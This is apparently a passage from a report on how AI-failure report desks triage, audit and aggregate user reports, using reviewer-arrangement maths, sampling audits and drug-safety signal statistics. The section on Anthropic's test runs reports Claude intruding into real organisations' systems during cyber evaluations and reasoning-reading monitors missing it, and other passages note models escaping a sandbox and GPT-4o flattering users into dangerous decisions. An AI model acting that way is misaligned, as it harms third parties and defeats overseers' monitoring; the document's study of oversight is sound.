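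At a redesigned desk, she answers no to the three opening questions, which classifies the report as a hazard. She enters the assistant's product name, marks the model as unknown and describes the pattern in her own words. Triage takes six minutes. The triager considers "hallucination" but sees that it doesn't explain why the omissions follow the bookings, so records "matches no category", holds the report for two weeks and notes that a second report or a simple test would justify escalation.

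On the review date, the owner of the category writes 20 fictional handovers that each include a fall. In ten, the assistant would have to book the visit, and in the other ten a nurse has already booked it. If the assistant omits six falls from the first group and none from the second, the owner has a case that an engineer can check, and perhaps the first entry in a new category. If the assistant mentions all 20 falls, the owner closes the report and records what the test covered. The second desk has then spent four extra minutes at intake and perhaps an hour on the test for a false alarm, which is reasonable only if triagers hold a small share of reports.

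### Whether a broad scope only lengthens the queue

Many programme managers would object that they already have too many reports. If a desk that receives 200 reports a week widens its scope and receives another 100, giving each new report a five-minute first reading adds more than eight hours of work a week. If Lipsky's point about demand holds here, the number of reports could keep rising.

FLARE-AI could also add to the load, because someone can send a worthless report to ten recipients at once and all ten have to read it. Security researchers warned Longpre and colleagues that near-identical reports might flood the system, and suggested software that compares meaning instead of exact wording. That would help with ordinary duplicates, but it might also match the care home's report to complaints about hallucinations.

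Still, narrowing the scope saves less time than it seems to. A triager has to read a report to find out that the list excludes it, and people like Brooks write to customer support when they find no better address. Staff therefore spend time reading these reports anyway, and the company learns nothing from them. A company could instead pay bounties only for a narrow list and accept everything else unpaid, which gives people who generate reports for money little reason to send more.

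The objection is strongest against the hold, because each held report needs a second look. If each review takes ten minutes, holding 5% of 200 weekly reports takes less than two hours of the owner's time a week, but if cautious triagers hold 40%, it takes more than 13. A desk can limit how many reports each triager holds, but it should not close the overflow as "informative". If the owner has time to review 20 reports a week and triagers hold 60, the desk can leave the other 40 marked unread. Managers then know how many warnings nobody has had time to consider, and can decide whether to pay for another reviewer.

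## How many people should read a report, and how can wrong closures be counted?

A manager who can pay for another reviewer has to decide whether that person will check the reports a colleague wants to pass on or the ones a colleague wants to close. Checking the reports to be passed on reduces false alarms but misses more real failures. Checking the reports to be closed catches some real failures but sends engineers more false alarms.

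### One approval or two

*The Architecture of Economic Systems*, by the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz (1986), compares these two arrangements. In a *hierarchy*, a project goes ahead only if every reader approves it, while in a *polyarchy* one approval is enough. Their paper is about projects, but the same reasoning applies to reports that staff pass on or close.

Suppose 1,000 reports arrive and 10 describe real failures. Each reader passes 60% of the real reports and 20% of the false ones, and the readers' mistakes are independent. One reader passes 6 real reports and 198 false ones. If two readers must both pass a report, a real one gets through with probability 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%. If either reader can pass it alone, a real report is rejected only if both readers close it, with probability 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%.

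| Arrangement | Real reports passed (of 10) | False reports passed (of 990) | Readings needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reader | 6 | 198 | 1,000 |
| Two readers, both must pass it | 3.6 | about 40 | 1,204 |
| Two readers, either may pass it | 8.4 | about 356 | 1,796 |
| Three readers, at least two must pass it | about 6.5 | about 103 | 3,000 |

The hierarchy needs fewer readings than the polyarchy because its second reader sees only the 204 reports that the first reader passed. In the polyarchy, the second reader reads the 796 reports that the first reader closed, and passes 2.4 real ones along with about 158 false ones.

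The better arrangement depends on how much each mistake costs. In the earlier threshold example, a wrong escalation costs the company 1 unit and a missed failure costs 200. At those values, a single reader's mistakes cost 998 units. Requiring two approvals raises this to about 1,320, and accepting either approval lowers it to about 676. With these readers, accepting either approval is better whenever a missed failure costs more than 66 times as much as a wrong escalation, before counting the cost of the reading.

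Bug bounty intake is often a hierarchy, in which each reviewer must pass a report before the next one sees it. If an AI agent, a platform analyst and a company engineer each passed 60% of real reports independently, only about 22% would get through all three. Actual losses are probably smaller, since the engineer receives a report that the analyst has already tested and written up. The US Securities and Exchange Commission has at least two attorneys evaluate every tip, according to National Law Review. A second attorney protects good tips only if either attorney can advance a tip over the other's objection, and makes losing them more likely if both must agree.

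The case for a hierarchy gets stronger as the share of worthless reports rises. If false reports in the example rise tenfold to 9,900 while real ones stay at 10, the loss is about 3,880 units when either approval is enough and about 1,680 when both are required. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, prove a general version of this result, that an organisation should require more agreement when the pool of projects is worse. A desk that received many worthless reports and applied one rule to all of them would have good reason to require two approvals, but it would then reject 64% of the reports of real failures. It could instead require two approvals for familiar types of report that are usually worthless, and only one for a report that matches no category.

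The 1988 paper also covers committees, in which every member reads every report and a set number must approve it. The three-reader committee in the table makes fewer mistakes of both kinds than a single reader. A committee of 25 such readers that passes any report approved by at least 10 of them would pass about 9.9 of the 10 real reports and only about 17 false ones. But as *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (1985) puts it, "What prevents perfect decision making is the cost," and this committee would need 25,000 readings.

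These results assume each reader's skill is fixed. Sah and Stiglitz show that readers who are right more often than not about both kinds of project have no reason to vote differently in a larger committee. The proof doesn't cover a triager who skims a report because a colleague will also read it.

### Readers who make the same mistakes

Independence is the weakest assumption in the example. Two triagers at one company learn from the same manual, use the same scope list and have seen the same junk reports. If the first closes a report as a "hallucination", the second will probably think it is one too.

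In the extreme case, every reader recognises the same 6 real reports and misses the same 4. Each reader still passes 60%, but a second reader catches none of the 4 that the first missed. This is most likely with new types of failure, because neither reader has a category for them.

AI readers may be more likely than human readers to make the same mistakes as each other. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often choose the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models do so more often. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X, which have no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

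Suppose these correlations between forecast errors also applied to two triagers' decisions to close real reports. If each triager closes 4 in 10 real reports, the chance that both close the same one is 0.16 plus 0.24 times the correlation. If either triager can pass a report, together they catch about 7.9 of 10 real reports at a correlation of 0.2, and about 6.6 at 0.77. One triager alone would catch 6, so at the higher correlation the second adds only about half a report. These results are only an illustration, because nobody has measured the correlation for triage and forecast errors differ from decisions to close reports.

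A majority vote among several models doesn't solve the problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority answer was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. A desk could keep correct minority answers by passing on any report that at least one model flags, but it would also pass on many more false reports. If 15 independent readers each passed 20% of false reports, together they would pass more than 96% of them.

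A more promising approach is to choose a second reader likely to make different mistakes, such as a safety researcher who reads reports that a security analyst has closed. The second reader should also see the original report without the first reader's verdict or summary, unlike the FBI supervisor in the Cruz case.

### Re-reading a random sample of closures

Having a second person read every closed report takes a lot of staff time, and it can't show how many failures both readers missed. A company can estimate the number of wrong closures with much less work by drawing closed reports at random and having someone reread them. The rereader shouldn't know the first decision, so the company should mix in some reports that triagers passed.

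Suppose a desk closed 5,000 reports last year, and reviewers carefully re-read 300 of them and find 3 wrong closures. That is 1% of the sample, so the best estimate for the year is 50. But chance could easily have made the count one or seven instead of three. The standard exact calculation gives a 95% range of roughly 10 to 145 wrong closures for the year. A range calculated this way contains the true number in at least 95% of samples. Re-reading 1,200 reports and finding 12 wrong closures would give the same estimate of 50 with a range of about 26 to 87, so re-reading four times as many reports roughly halves the width of the range.

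If the desk finds no wrong closures among the 300, up to about 50 of the 5,000 may still be wrong. If 1% of all closures were wrong, the chance of drawing 300 correct ones in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the desk can be reasonably confident that the true rate is not much higher than 1%. Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three, which puts the upper limit at about 3/*n* after zero findings in *n* cases.

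METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, reported in August that an initial scan of its evaluations had found no evidence of AI agents hacking third parties. An outsider can't turn this zero into an upper limit on the rate of hacking without knowing how many runs METR scanned and having some idea of how reliably the scan detects hacking. METR promised a more detailed update.

A disagreement between the two readers should count as a wrong closure only after someone has investigated the report and confirmed the failure. Suppose the 300 reports include 3 real failures, and the re-reader is no better than the original triagers. The re-reader will pass 60% of the 3 real reports and 20% of the 297 false ones, or about 61 reports. Counting all of these as wrong closures would give a rate of 20% when the true rate is 1%. Investigating the 61 reports at an hour each would take longer than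 the re-reading. Re-readers also miss some real failures. If they miss 40% of them, 3 confirmed cases imply about 5 in the sample and about 83 in the year.

Child protection agencies have tried several versions of this audit. *Florida Department of Children and Families Hotline Case Review* (Costello, 2016) describes a review of a random sample of calls that Florida's child abuse hotline had screened out in the last three months of 2015. The reviewers read the written reports and listened to the recordings, so they could notice what the call-taker had left out. An AI company can do the same by giving re-readers the reporter's own message and attachments.

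Agencies audit the reports they accepted more often than the ones they rejected. In another review of the hotline, Action for Child Protection, the organisation that Costello directs, judged that 51 reports needed an immediate response, while the hotline's staff had marked only 27. It ran out of time to review any reports that staff had screened out. A federal audit of West Virginia's child protective services by HHS OIG, the inspector general of the US health department, also sampled only accepted reports. It drew 100 of 23,759, found that staff had broken at least one state requirement in 91 of them, and projected 21,621 such reports for the whole year, according to The Inter-Mountain's *Federal audit review finds issues with Justice era child protective services* (2025). A broken requirement does not necessarily mean a wrong decision. The same statistical method applies to closures, but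 an audit of accepted reports cannot find any that the state wrongly turned away.

Illinois law requires the state's child welfare agency to review a random sample of at least 5% of the reports about school-age children that it intends to classify as "unfounded", according to the Illinois Department of Children and Family Services' *PA 101-0528 Unfounded Review Reports/Indicated Review Report* (2024). The reviewer is an area administrator who knows the proposed finding, so the check isn't blind. The review also comes after an investigation, while most closures at an AI intake desk come before one.

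### Sampling the odd reports more heavily

Most of a simple random sample will be spam and duplicates. *Stratified sampling* avoids this by dividing the closures into groups and taking a larger share of the more interesting ones. Suppose 500 of the 5,000 closures carry a vague code such as "informative" and the other 4,500 are ordinary. The desk re-reads 150 from each group and finds 3 wrong closures among the vague ones and 1 among the ordinary ones.

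Each vague report in the sample stands for 3.3 reports in the files, and each ordinary one stands for 30. The estimate is therefore 10 wrong closures among the vague reports and 30 among the ordinary ones, or 40 in total. Ignoring the weights and applying the sample's rate of 4 in 300 to all 5,000 reports would give 67. A desk should keep sampling the ordinary reports because there are so many of them that they could account for most of the missed failures, even with a low rate of wrong closures. The estimate of 30 could easily be far off, though, because it rests on one report.

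Reports closed by software should be a separate group in the audit. Reviewers could re-read a few hundred reports that HackerOne's AI agents closed, without seeing the agents' decisions, to estimate the agents' error rate, which is currently missing. The same audit would help Elastic measure how often its system wrongly rejects reports. Companies can't sample reports blocked by a cap or a form unless they keep copies.

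The count of wrong closures should reflect how serious each reported failure was. A desk that wrongly closes 50 reports of small display errors is doing better than one that wrongly closes a single report of a chatbot recommending fatal doses.

### Planted reports

A desk can also test its triagers with reports of failures it already knows are real. Someone writes each report as an ordinary reporter would, submits it under an invented name and records what happens. If triagers pass 24 of 40 such reports, they catch about 60% of real failures, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 43% to 75%.

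The catch rate on planted reports gives a second way to estimate wrong closures. Suppose engineers confirmed 30 real failures among the year's genuine reports. If triagers caught 60% of the real failures, there were about 50 in all, so about 20 were wrongly closed. Given the range for the catch rate, that number could be from 10 to 40. If re-reading closed reports gives an estimate of 50 and planted reports give 20, the planted failures may be easier to recognise than the ones triagers miss.

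Planted reports also give triagers practice and feedback, which helped people find rare targets in the visual search experiments. But the tests take up triage time, staff will learn to spot unconvincing fakes, and someone must intercept a planted report before an engineer spends an afternoon on it.

The method's main limit is that testers can only plant failures they already know about. A partial solution is to use failures that the company has only recently understood. For example, a tester could rewrite Allan Brooks's complaint with different details and send it to support agents who have never heard of him. That would measure how well the desk handles a failure new to its staff, which is the closest a planted report can come to testing a failure new to everybody.

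### Anthropic's search of 141,006 test runs

In July 2026, Anthropic reviewed records that nobody had complained about. OpenAI had disclosed on 21 July that some of its models had escaped a sealed test environment and reached Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) both report that this prompted Anthropic to look for similar events. According to Anthropic's report, staff reviewed 141,006 runs of hacking exercises in which Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents, spread over six runs, in which it had broken into real organisations' systems.

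Claude was told during the exercises that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. There were three incidents, the earliest in April. In one, Claude published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems within about an hour. Anthropic and Irregular, the partner that built the exercises, had not known about the open connection, and the two victims that Anthropic reached had not noticed the intrusions. But Anthropic identified all three incidents within a day of starting the review. It acknowledges that both companies could have examined the records more thoroughly before then.

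Random sampling would almost certainly have missed these intrusions. A sample of 300 runs would have had about a 1.3% chance of including any of the six, and a 95% chance would have required reading about 55,000 runs. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of evaluation transcripts after the fact. Sampling is useful for estimating how often common errors occur, but it is a poor way to find rare disasters. To find those, an organisation needs to know what to search for, and Anthropic knew because OpenAI had just described it.

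Anthropic's first search used an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, and the agent missed some, according to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Staff discovered the gap in August while gathering material for METR, and the missing transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts in two stages. The first stage flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. In the second, Claude reviewed the flagged transcripts, found the four known incidents again and found no others as severe.

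This two-stage search was a hierarchy, because an intrusion had to pass both filters to reach a person. The 472 million transcripts that the first stage dropped never reached the second, and re-reading a random sample of them would show how much the first stage misses. The four known incidents served as a small planted test, but a search that detected such incidents only half the time would still find all four one time in 16.

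Claude was also reviewing Claude. In a separate test, Anthropic found that new monitors that read a model's reasoning would have missed the software package incident, because Claude had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated and this persuaded them. Other monitors, which can block actions as they happen, reliably caught the behaviour.

Re-examining logs can reveal failures that no one reported, because a log records events whether or not anybody noticed them. The four intrusions were missed detections, not wrong closures, because nobody had closed a report about them. Re-reading closed reports can reveal failures that a log search would miss. The person who reported the problem may have noticed something odd that no search term would match, or the event may have happened on a customer's computer and left no log at the company. But closed reports are often incomplete, and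 someone may have to reproduce the failure before they can judge it.

Anthropic also disclosed errors much closer to wrong closure. Its automated monitors flag faulty training environments (the simulated tasks on which a model practises), and people then decide whether each flag is right. Anthropic found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct flags as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in training for longer than they should have. By spring 2026, problems were arriving faster than the company could filter or fix them. This is rare first-hand evidence that staff at an AI company wrongly dismiss warnings under a heavy workload, although Anthropic doesn't blame the workload for the dismissals or publish how many there were. The company is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

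### What counts as the right answer for a new failure

An audit needs a correct answer to compare with the triager's decision. If a report says a password can be stolen, an engineer can easily get that answer by testing whether the theft works, but experts may not agree that a new type of failure counts as one.

Anthropic changed its verdict on the intrusions within six weeks. In July it judged them closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the model, because Claude had apparently believed the targets were part of the exercise. In September, after testing how Claude behaved with altered evidence in the transcripts, it concluded that Claude had interpreted the evidence in a biased way and acted recklessly. It regretted making strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed". An auditor who had used the July verdict as the correct answer would have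 marked a reviewer wrong for suspecting the model.

Auditors can avoid some of this trouble by judging whether the closure was justified before judging whether the failure was real. The re-reader first sees only what the triager had, and judges whether it showed that the report was false, already known or already being handled by someone capable. If it didn't, the closure was unjustified, even if the report later proves worthless. The re-reader can then use everything learned since to judge whether the failure was real. Keeping the steps apart limits hindsight bias and distinguishes careless triagers from those whose justified closures turned out to be wrong.

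Some reports will remain undecided, and the audit should count them separately. If 3 of 300 closures were wrong and experts can't settle another 6, the estimate for 5,000 closures is between 50 and 150 wrong ones, before adding the uncertainty from sampling. Forcing a verdict on the 6 would make the result look more precise than it is. Experts from different fields should judge these reports independently before discussing them, because a security engineer and a psychologist might disagree about Brooks's transcripts for reasons the company needs to hear. Some of these reports may make sense only alongside similar ones.

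### Do audits make staff more careful or more defensive?

Even a small audit could make closing a report feel much less safe to the triager. Re-reading 300 of 5,000 closures covers 6% of them. In the earlier example, where only 2% of wrong closures came to light, this would lower the triager's threshold for escalating a report from 20% to about 6%, provided that re-readers recognised every mistake.

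Whether that makes triagers careful depends on how managers treat those whose mistakes are found. If managers punish wrong closures, a triager can avoid blame by passing every report on, an extreme form of the FBI's overcorrection after the Parkland shooting. An audit should therefore sample the reports that triagers passed as well as those they closed. Triagers can also protect themselves by writing longer reasons for the same decisions, which is a particular danger if the audit checks only whether the file is complete.

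People may also mislead the auditors. In 2021, the SEC's inspector general audited how the agency handled tips. Bloomberg Law's *Former SEC Ombudsman Misled Congress and IG, Probe Alleges* reports that investigators later alleged the ombudsman had responded with a spreadsheet that credited the office with tips other people had generated. One allegation can't show how common this is, but auditors should draw their sample from the original inbox, not from a list the desk prepares.

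Anthropic said its July review followed a "blameless postmortem culture", which resembles how the less defensive German teams looked for causes instead of culprits. For a triage desk, this would mean telling triagers privately which closures were wrong and why, so that they can learn from them, and giving managers only the totals. Complete anonymity would go too far, since a manager has to know if one person keeps closing reports unread.

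These guesses are reasonable, but nobody has published a test of how audits affect people who triage AI reports. A company could run one by telling a randomly chosen half of its triagers that their closures will be re-read, then sending both halves the same planted reports. Audits would have made triagers more careful if the audited half passed more of the real failures without passing many more of the false ones. If they passed more of both, they would only have shifted the risk of blame to the engineers.

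## How can many weak reports reveal a new type of failure?

An auditor who rereads closed reports one at a time can agree with every closure and still miss a dangerous failure. Suppose four care homes each report that an AI assistant left a resident's fall out of a handover note. A different triager reads each report and thinks there is a 1% chance that a systematic fault caused the omission. If the engineers' queue is already full of reports with at least a 10% chance of describing a real fault, each triager is right to close the report.

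One person who read all four reports would reach a different conclusion. Suppose such reports are ten times as likely to arrive if the fault exists as if it doesn't. The odds of a fault are 1 to 99 after the first report, and each further report multiplies them by ten. The chance of a fault rises to about 9% after the second report, 50% after the third and 91% after the fourth. This calculation holds only if the reports are independent. If all four managers had read the same blog post about omitted falls, the last three reports would add much less evidence.

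Case-by-case triage loses this evidence because every triager starts again from 1%. Elastic's AI triage system also starts afresh with every report. Triagers also close repeated reports as duplicates, although the repetition suggests that the fault is systematic. At NHTSA, complaints about the GM ignition switch were filed under several codes, and it took a state trooper to read five of them together.

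### How drug-safety agencies compare reports

A doctor whose patient falls ill after taking a new drug usually can't tell whether the drug caused the illness. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) collects reports of suspected side effects in a database called EudraVigilance. Its *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017) recommends summary statistics for databases that receive too many reports for staff to scrutinise each one. These statistics are usually used to detect *disproportionate reporting*, where an event makes up a larger share of the reports about one drug than of the reports about all other drugs.

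The same method could work for AI models. Suppose a database holds 10,000 reports, 400 of them about a new model, and someone has marked every report in which an assistant left out an event that it should have acted on:

| | Mention an omitted event | Don't mention one | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model | 8 (*a*) | 392 (*b*) | 400 |
| Other models | 20 (*c*) | 9,580 (*d*) | 9,600 |

The *proportional reporting ratio* (PRR) divides the first model's share by the share for all the others:

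PRR = [a / (a + b)] ÷ [c / (c + d)]

Here, omitted events are mentioned in 8 of the 400 reports about the new model (2%) and 20 of the 9,600 other reports (about 0.21%), so the ratio is 9.6. If the two rates were the same, the 400 reports would include about one mention instead of eight.

A ratio based on a handful of reports could be high by chance. The EMA has therefore tested a rule that flags a drug and an event only if at least three reports name both and the lower end of the ratio's 95% confidence interval is above 1. The interval in the example runs from about 4.3 to 22, so the rule would flag the new model. Three mentions would have been just enough, giving a ratio of 3.6 and a lower limit of 1.07.

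The agency applied this rule to old data in *Validation of statistical signal detection procedures in eudravigilance post-authorization data* (2010). Between 2003 and 2007, 405 important side effects were added to the official information about 191 products. The rule would have flagged 217 of them (54%) earlier than the agency's usual methods did, by an average of almost two and a half years. It would have flagged 79 later and missed 109 (27%) for the whole study period. Staff would have had to assess about seven flags for each side effect caught early. That is a modest amount of work for years of warning about a harmful drug, but the agency uses the ratio alongside other methods because of the side effects it misses.

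Few potential signals lead to action. According to a Japanese digest by NIHS, a government health institute, the EMA reviewed 1,254 potential signals in 2024, about 74% of which came from monitoring EudraVigilance. The agency's safety committee assessed 71 confirmed signals, and 32 of those led to changes in product information.

### What the ratio leaves out

A ratio of 9.6 doesn't establish that the new model causes more omissions. Its developer may have sold it mainly to care homes, where staff notice at once if it leaves out a resident's fall, while most users of other models ask for recipes and would have no similar omissions to report.

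The ratio also doesn't measure how often the failure happens. The 2% is a share of reports, not of conversations, and most people who see a failure never report it. The ratio also depends on the number of unrelated reports. If users of the new model send another 3,600 complaints about login problems, the share of its reports that describe omitted events falls to 8 in 4,000 and the ratio falls to 0.96, although the eight reported failures are the same.

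Publicity distorts the ratio in the other direction. If a newspaper covers omitted falls and twelve more users of the new model then report them, the ratio rises to about 23 without any change in the model. The European Medicines Agency lists unfounded safety scares, duplicate reports and rapid growth in a product's use among the reasons report counts can rise without a new danger. General publicity about a product affects the ratio less than it affects raw counts, because it brings in complaints of every kind.

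A failure that affects every model equally produces a ratio of 1, so the ratio doesn't reveal it. This is a bigger problem for AI than for drugs because some flaws affect many general-purpose systems at once, as Longpre and colleagues point out. An analyst could instead compare this month's reports with last year's, which is also a sensible way to check a model after an update. The EMA suggests a similar comparison for problems that change over time, such as manufacturing faults, but notes that researchers have done little to test how well it works.

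The most serious limit for new failures is that somebody has to code the trait before anyone can count it. Drug agencies code reports with a standard dictionary of medical terms, but an AI desk without a code for omitted events might file all eight reports under "hallucination". Suppose 15% of each model's reports already have that code for other reasons. The new model would have 68 such reports out of 400, and the others 1,460 out of 9,600. The ratio would be only 1.12, with a lower limit of 0.90, so the rule would not flag it.

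### Aviation's expert readers

The US Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) avoids this limit by having experts read the written reports. It began after TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop near Washington in December 1974, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

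NASA has run ASRS since April 1976, separately from the aviation regulator that can punish pilots. According to its own history, *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), ASRS now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has received over 2.3 million in total. Pilots, flight attendants, controllers and mechanics sent 8,846 reports in February 2026, and ASRS issued 36 alerts that month.

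According to the *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts screen each report within five working days, give it a broad category and decide how much further work it needs. The analysts are experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics. If they spot a hazard, they can alert an organisation with the power to fix it. They combine reports about the same event into one record. If a report deserves closer study, an analyst may telephone the reporter. The analyst then codes the details, removes anything that identifies people and adds the result to a public database.

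An analyst who has flown for years can recognise a dangerous misunderstanding even if no code exists for it. ASRS also keeps the broad category of every report, including those that get no further analysis. But ASRS can't order repairs, and it acknowledges that nobody can know how many accidents it has prevented.

Close reading also takes a lot of staff time. In an older account by InvestigateWest, the system's director said that about ten part-time experts reviewed every report within three days but fully processed only 20%, though the share may be different now. With thousands of reports a month, two similar ones may also reach different analysts, who would have to remember or discuss them to see the connection. Close reading would be even harder for an AI company, because its products fail in hospitals, law firms and schools, and no small team has worked in all of them.

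### Grouping reports by machine

Software can compare far more reports than a person can remember, and it can group them without anyone naming the failure in advance. A language model converts each report into a long list of numbers, so that reports with similar meanings get similar numbers. A second program groups the reports whose numbers are similar, and a person or another model then describes each group.

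*Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to feedback about software that listens to medical appointments and drafts the doctor's notes. Doctors in a large US hospital system had used it in 50,123 appointments and left 467 written comments. The researchers removed 77 comments that had little to do with safety and grouped the remaining 390. The largest group, with 72 comments (18.5%), concerned medication errors such as wrong names and doses.

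One of their groups, 67 comments about sleep medicine, appeared to come from a single specialist who left a lot of feedback. An analyst who treated these as 67 independent reports would greatly overstate the evidence, so a desk should count distinct reporters as well as reports. The first attempt at grouping also labelled 148 comments as noise, although some of them clearly described safety problems. "Noise" is a residual category, like "other" on a form, and someone should be responsible for reading the comments placed in it.

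Another limitation is that only 55 of the 470 doctors wrote any comments, and the others may have corrected the same errors without mentioning them. The comments therefore establish that medication errors occurred, but not how common they were.

In a larger study, *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026) tested whether grouping could give early warning. They analysed 137,154 posts from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT, using software that learned recurring topics from the posts and raised an alert if a chosen topic became significantly more common. Posts about using ChatGPT for therapy began to rise soon after OpenAI released its GPT-4o model in May 2024. The earliest alert would have come on 29 October 2024, more than four months before puzzling emails about ChatGPT reached Sam Altman and about six months before Allan Brooks's conversations began.

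The result is impressive, but the researchers chose to watch therapy because they already knew it mattered. Someone choosing in 2024 might have picked another topic. The software also needed up-to-date topics. The set it had learned by March 2023 included therapy but described it too poorly to raise any alert. More posts about therapy do not mean more harm, since many of the people who wrote them were grateful. An alert in October 2024 would have given OpenAI a reason to read the posts, but staff would still have had to recognise the danger.

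Companies could group conversations instead of complaints, as Anthropic does with its Clio system. But the Reddit study suggests that complaints are worth grouping too, because they can show that a rare use matters a great deal to the people affected. OpenAI's usage study found that about 2% of ChatGPT messages concerned companionship or emotional matters. Yet when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, emotional attachment or support figured in at least 30% of the forum's posts that made the main complaints about the change. Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male and educated, so the 30% may not hold for ChatGPT's users in general.

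### A proposal for aggregated individual reporting

Jessica Dai, the lead author of both studies, has also proposed a permanent reporting system for this kind of evidence. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) defines it by three parts. People affected by a particular AI system report their experiences with it. An administrator combines the reports over time to learn how the AI system behaves. The administrator then acts when the combined reports meet certain conditions, for example by returning to an earlier model if many users report dangerous flattery.

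Neither incident databases nor bug bounties fit this definition, because incident databases cover many systems and mostly record news events, while bug bounties usually settle one report at a time. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau shows why the second and third parts of the definition matter. It forwards each complaint to the bank concerned, which must respond, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement action that came from patterns in its database, even though academics have found such patterns in the same complaints. The US vaccine reporting system, by contrast, exists to find side effects that are unusually common across reports.

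ChatGPT's users once did something similar by accident. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o made it flatter people and endorse dangerous decisions, such as stopping medication. Users posted examples on Twitter, where likes and reposts showed how widespread the problem was, and OpenAI withdrew the update after about a week. The flattery was easy to demonstrate and often funny, but posts about a fault that affects only users of a particular medical product would be unlikely to spread in the same way.

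The choice of administrator affects what can follow an alert. The developer knows when it changed the model and can reverse the change, but it can also ignore or hide the alert. A hospital that uses the model can warn its staff and press the developer to fix the model. An outside group can publicise a pattern or go to court, but it sees little beyond the reports and may run out of money.

### Testing after every report

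An administrator who checks for a pattern every day will eventually find one by chance. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, address this with a *sequential test*, which stays valid however often the administrator checks the data. The test looks for evidence that a group's share of the reports is more than β times its share of the population, for a chosen β. If young men are 10% of vaccinated people and β is 2, the test looks for evidence that they file more than 20% of the reports.

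One version works like a gambler who starts with 1 unit and bets on each new report from the group. The odds are set so that the gambler can't expect to profit unless the group really exceeds its limit. If the group is within its limit, the chance of ever reaching 290 units, and so raising a false alarm, is at most 1 in 290. With 29 groups, each with its own gambler, the chance of any false alarm is at most 29 in 290, or 10%, even if the test runs forever.

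Dai and colleagues replayed US reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after COVID-19 vaccination. With β set to 2, this version identified men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March 2021. Across three versions and three values of β, the number of reports needed ranged from 34 to 111. But doctors' case studies had already pointed to myocarditis, so the test identified who was affected by a known problem and would not have discovered the problem on its own.

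Interpreting an alarm requires two assumptions. The administrator has to know each group's share of the population, which an outsider may not know for an AI model. The administrator also has to limit how much more readily the group reports harm. If β is the group's over-representation and *b* is its tendency to report relative to the average, then

relative risk of harm ≥ β / b

Suppose users of a new model are 4% of all users but file 7% of the reports about omitted events, which is 1.75 times their share. If they report harm at most 1.25 times as readily as the average user, their risk is at least 1.4 times the average. But if they are early adopters who report twice as readily, their risk could be as low as 0.875 times the average, and the extra reports may only reflect their greater willingness to report.

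Simulated complaints about mortgage refusals showed that this can fail badly. The researchers wanted to find groups whose members were often refused despite healthy finances. In one simulation, the applicants in the worst financial position complained most. With β at 1.6, the fastest version of the test raised an alarm after an average of 271 complaints, but the average risk in the groups it flagged first was only 5% higher than among all applicants. A slower version took 1,688 complaints and found groups with a risk 71% above average.

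### What a desk would have to keep

None of these methods works on reports that a company has deleted. When the first of the eight reports about omitted events arrives, nobody knows that seven more will follow, so the desk has to keep the report even after closing it. The desk also has to keep the reporter's own words, because a triager's summary such as "inaccurate notes" would leave nothing distinctive for an expert or a program to find.

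The model version matters as much as the text. Suppose the new model in the earlier example is an update to an existing product, and the form records only the product's name. Its 400 reports are then combined with 3,600 about the older version, 7 of which mention an omitted event. The product now has 15 mentions in 4,000 reports, and the remaining models have 13 in 6,000. The ratio falls from 9.6 to 1.7, and its lower limit of 0.82 is too low for a flag. Most users can't name the version they used, but a reporting button inside the product could attach it automatically. For reports that arrive by email, the date of the failure is a useful substitute for the version.

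Keeping all this puts people's privacy at risk. A complaint may contain medical details, a private conversation or a security flaw that nobody has fixed. ASRS protects its reporters by destroying the original reports after processing. Its public database keeps the fully processed reports with identifying details removed, but the wording of the rest is lost, so nobody can go back to it with a new question. A company could instead remove names, restrict access and delete the text after a fixed period, such as two years. Even then, a reader who had followed the news could identify Brooks from a nameless account of a recruiter who thought he had broken the internet's encryption.

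### Coordinated false reports

A rule that flags a model after three reports is easy to abuse. A competitor or an angry customer could open three accounts and ask a chatbot to write three different complaints. Dai and colleagues compare the danger to review bombing, in which crowds flood a product with hostile reviews. Someone could also hide a real pattern by sending thousands of unrelated complaints about the same model, as the login problems hid one in the earlier example.

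Counting distinct reporters helps catch a careless attacker who files fake reports, and a burst of new accounts within an hour should make an analyst suspicious. Similar wording is a weaker clue, because eight honest care home managers might use the same chatbot to edit their complaints. Requiring proof of identity would stop more fake reports but would also discourage frightened people from reporting.

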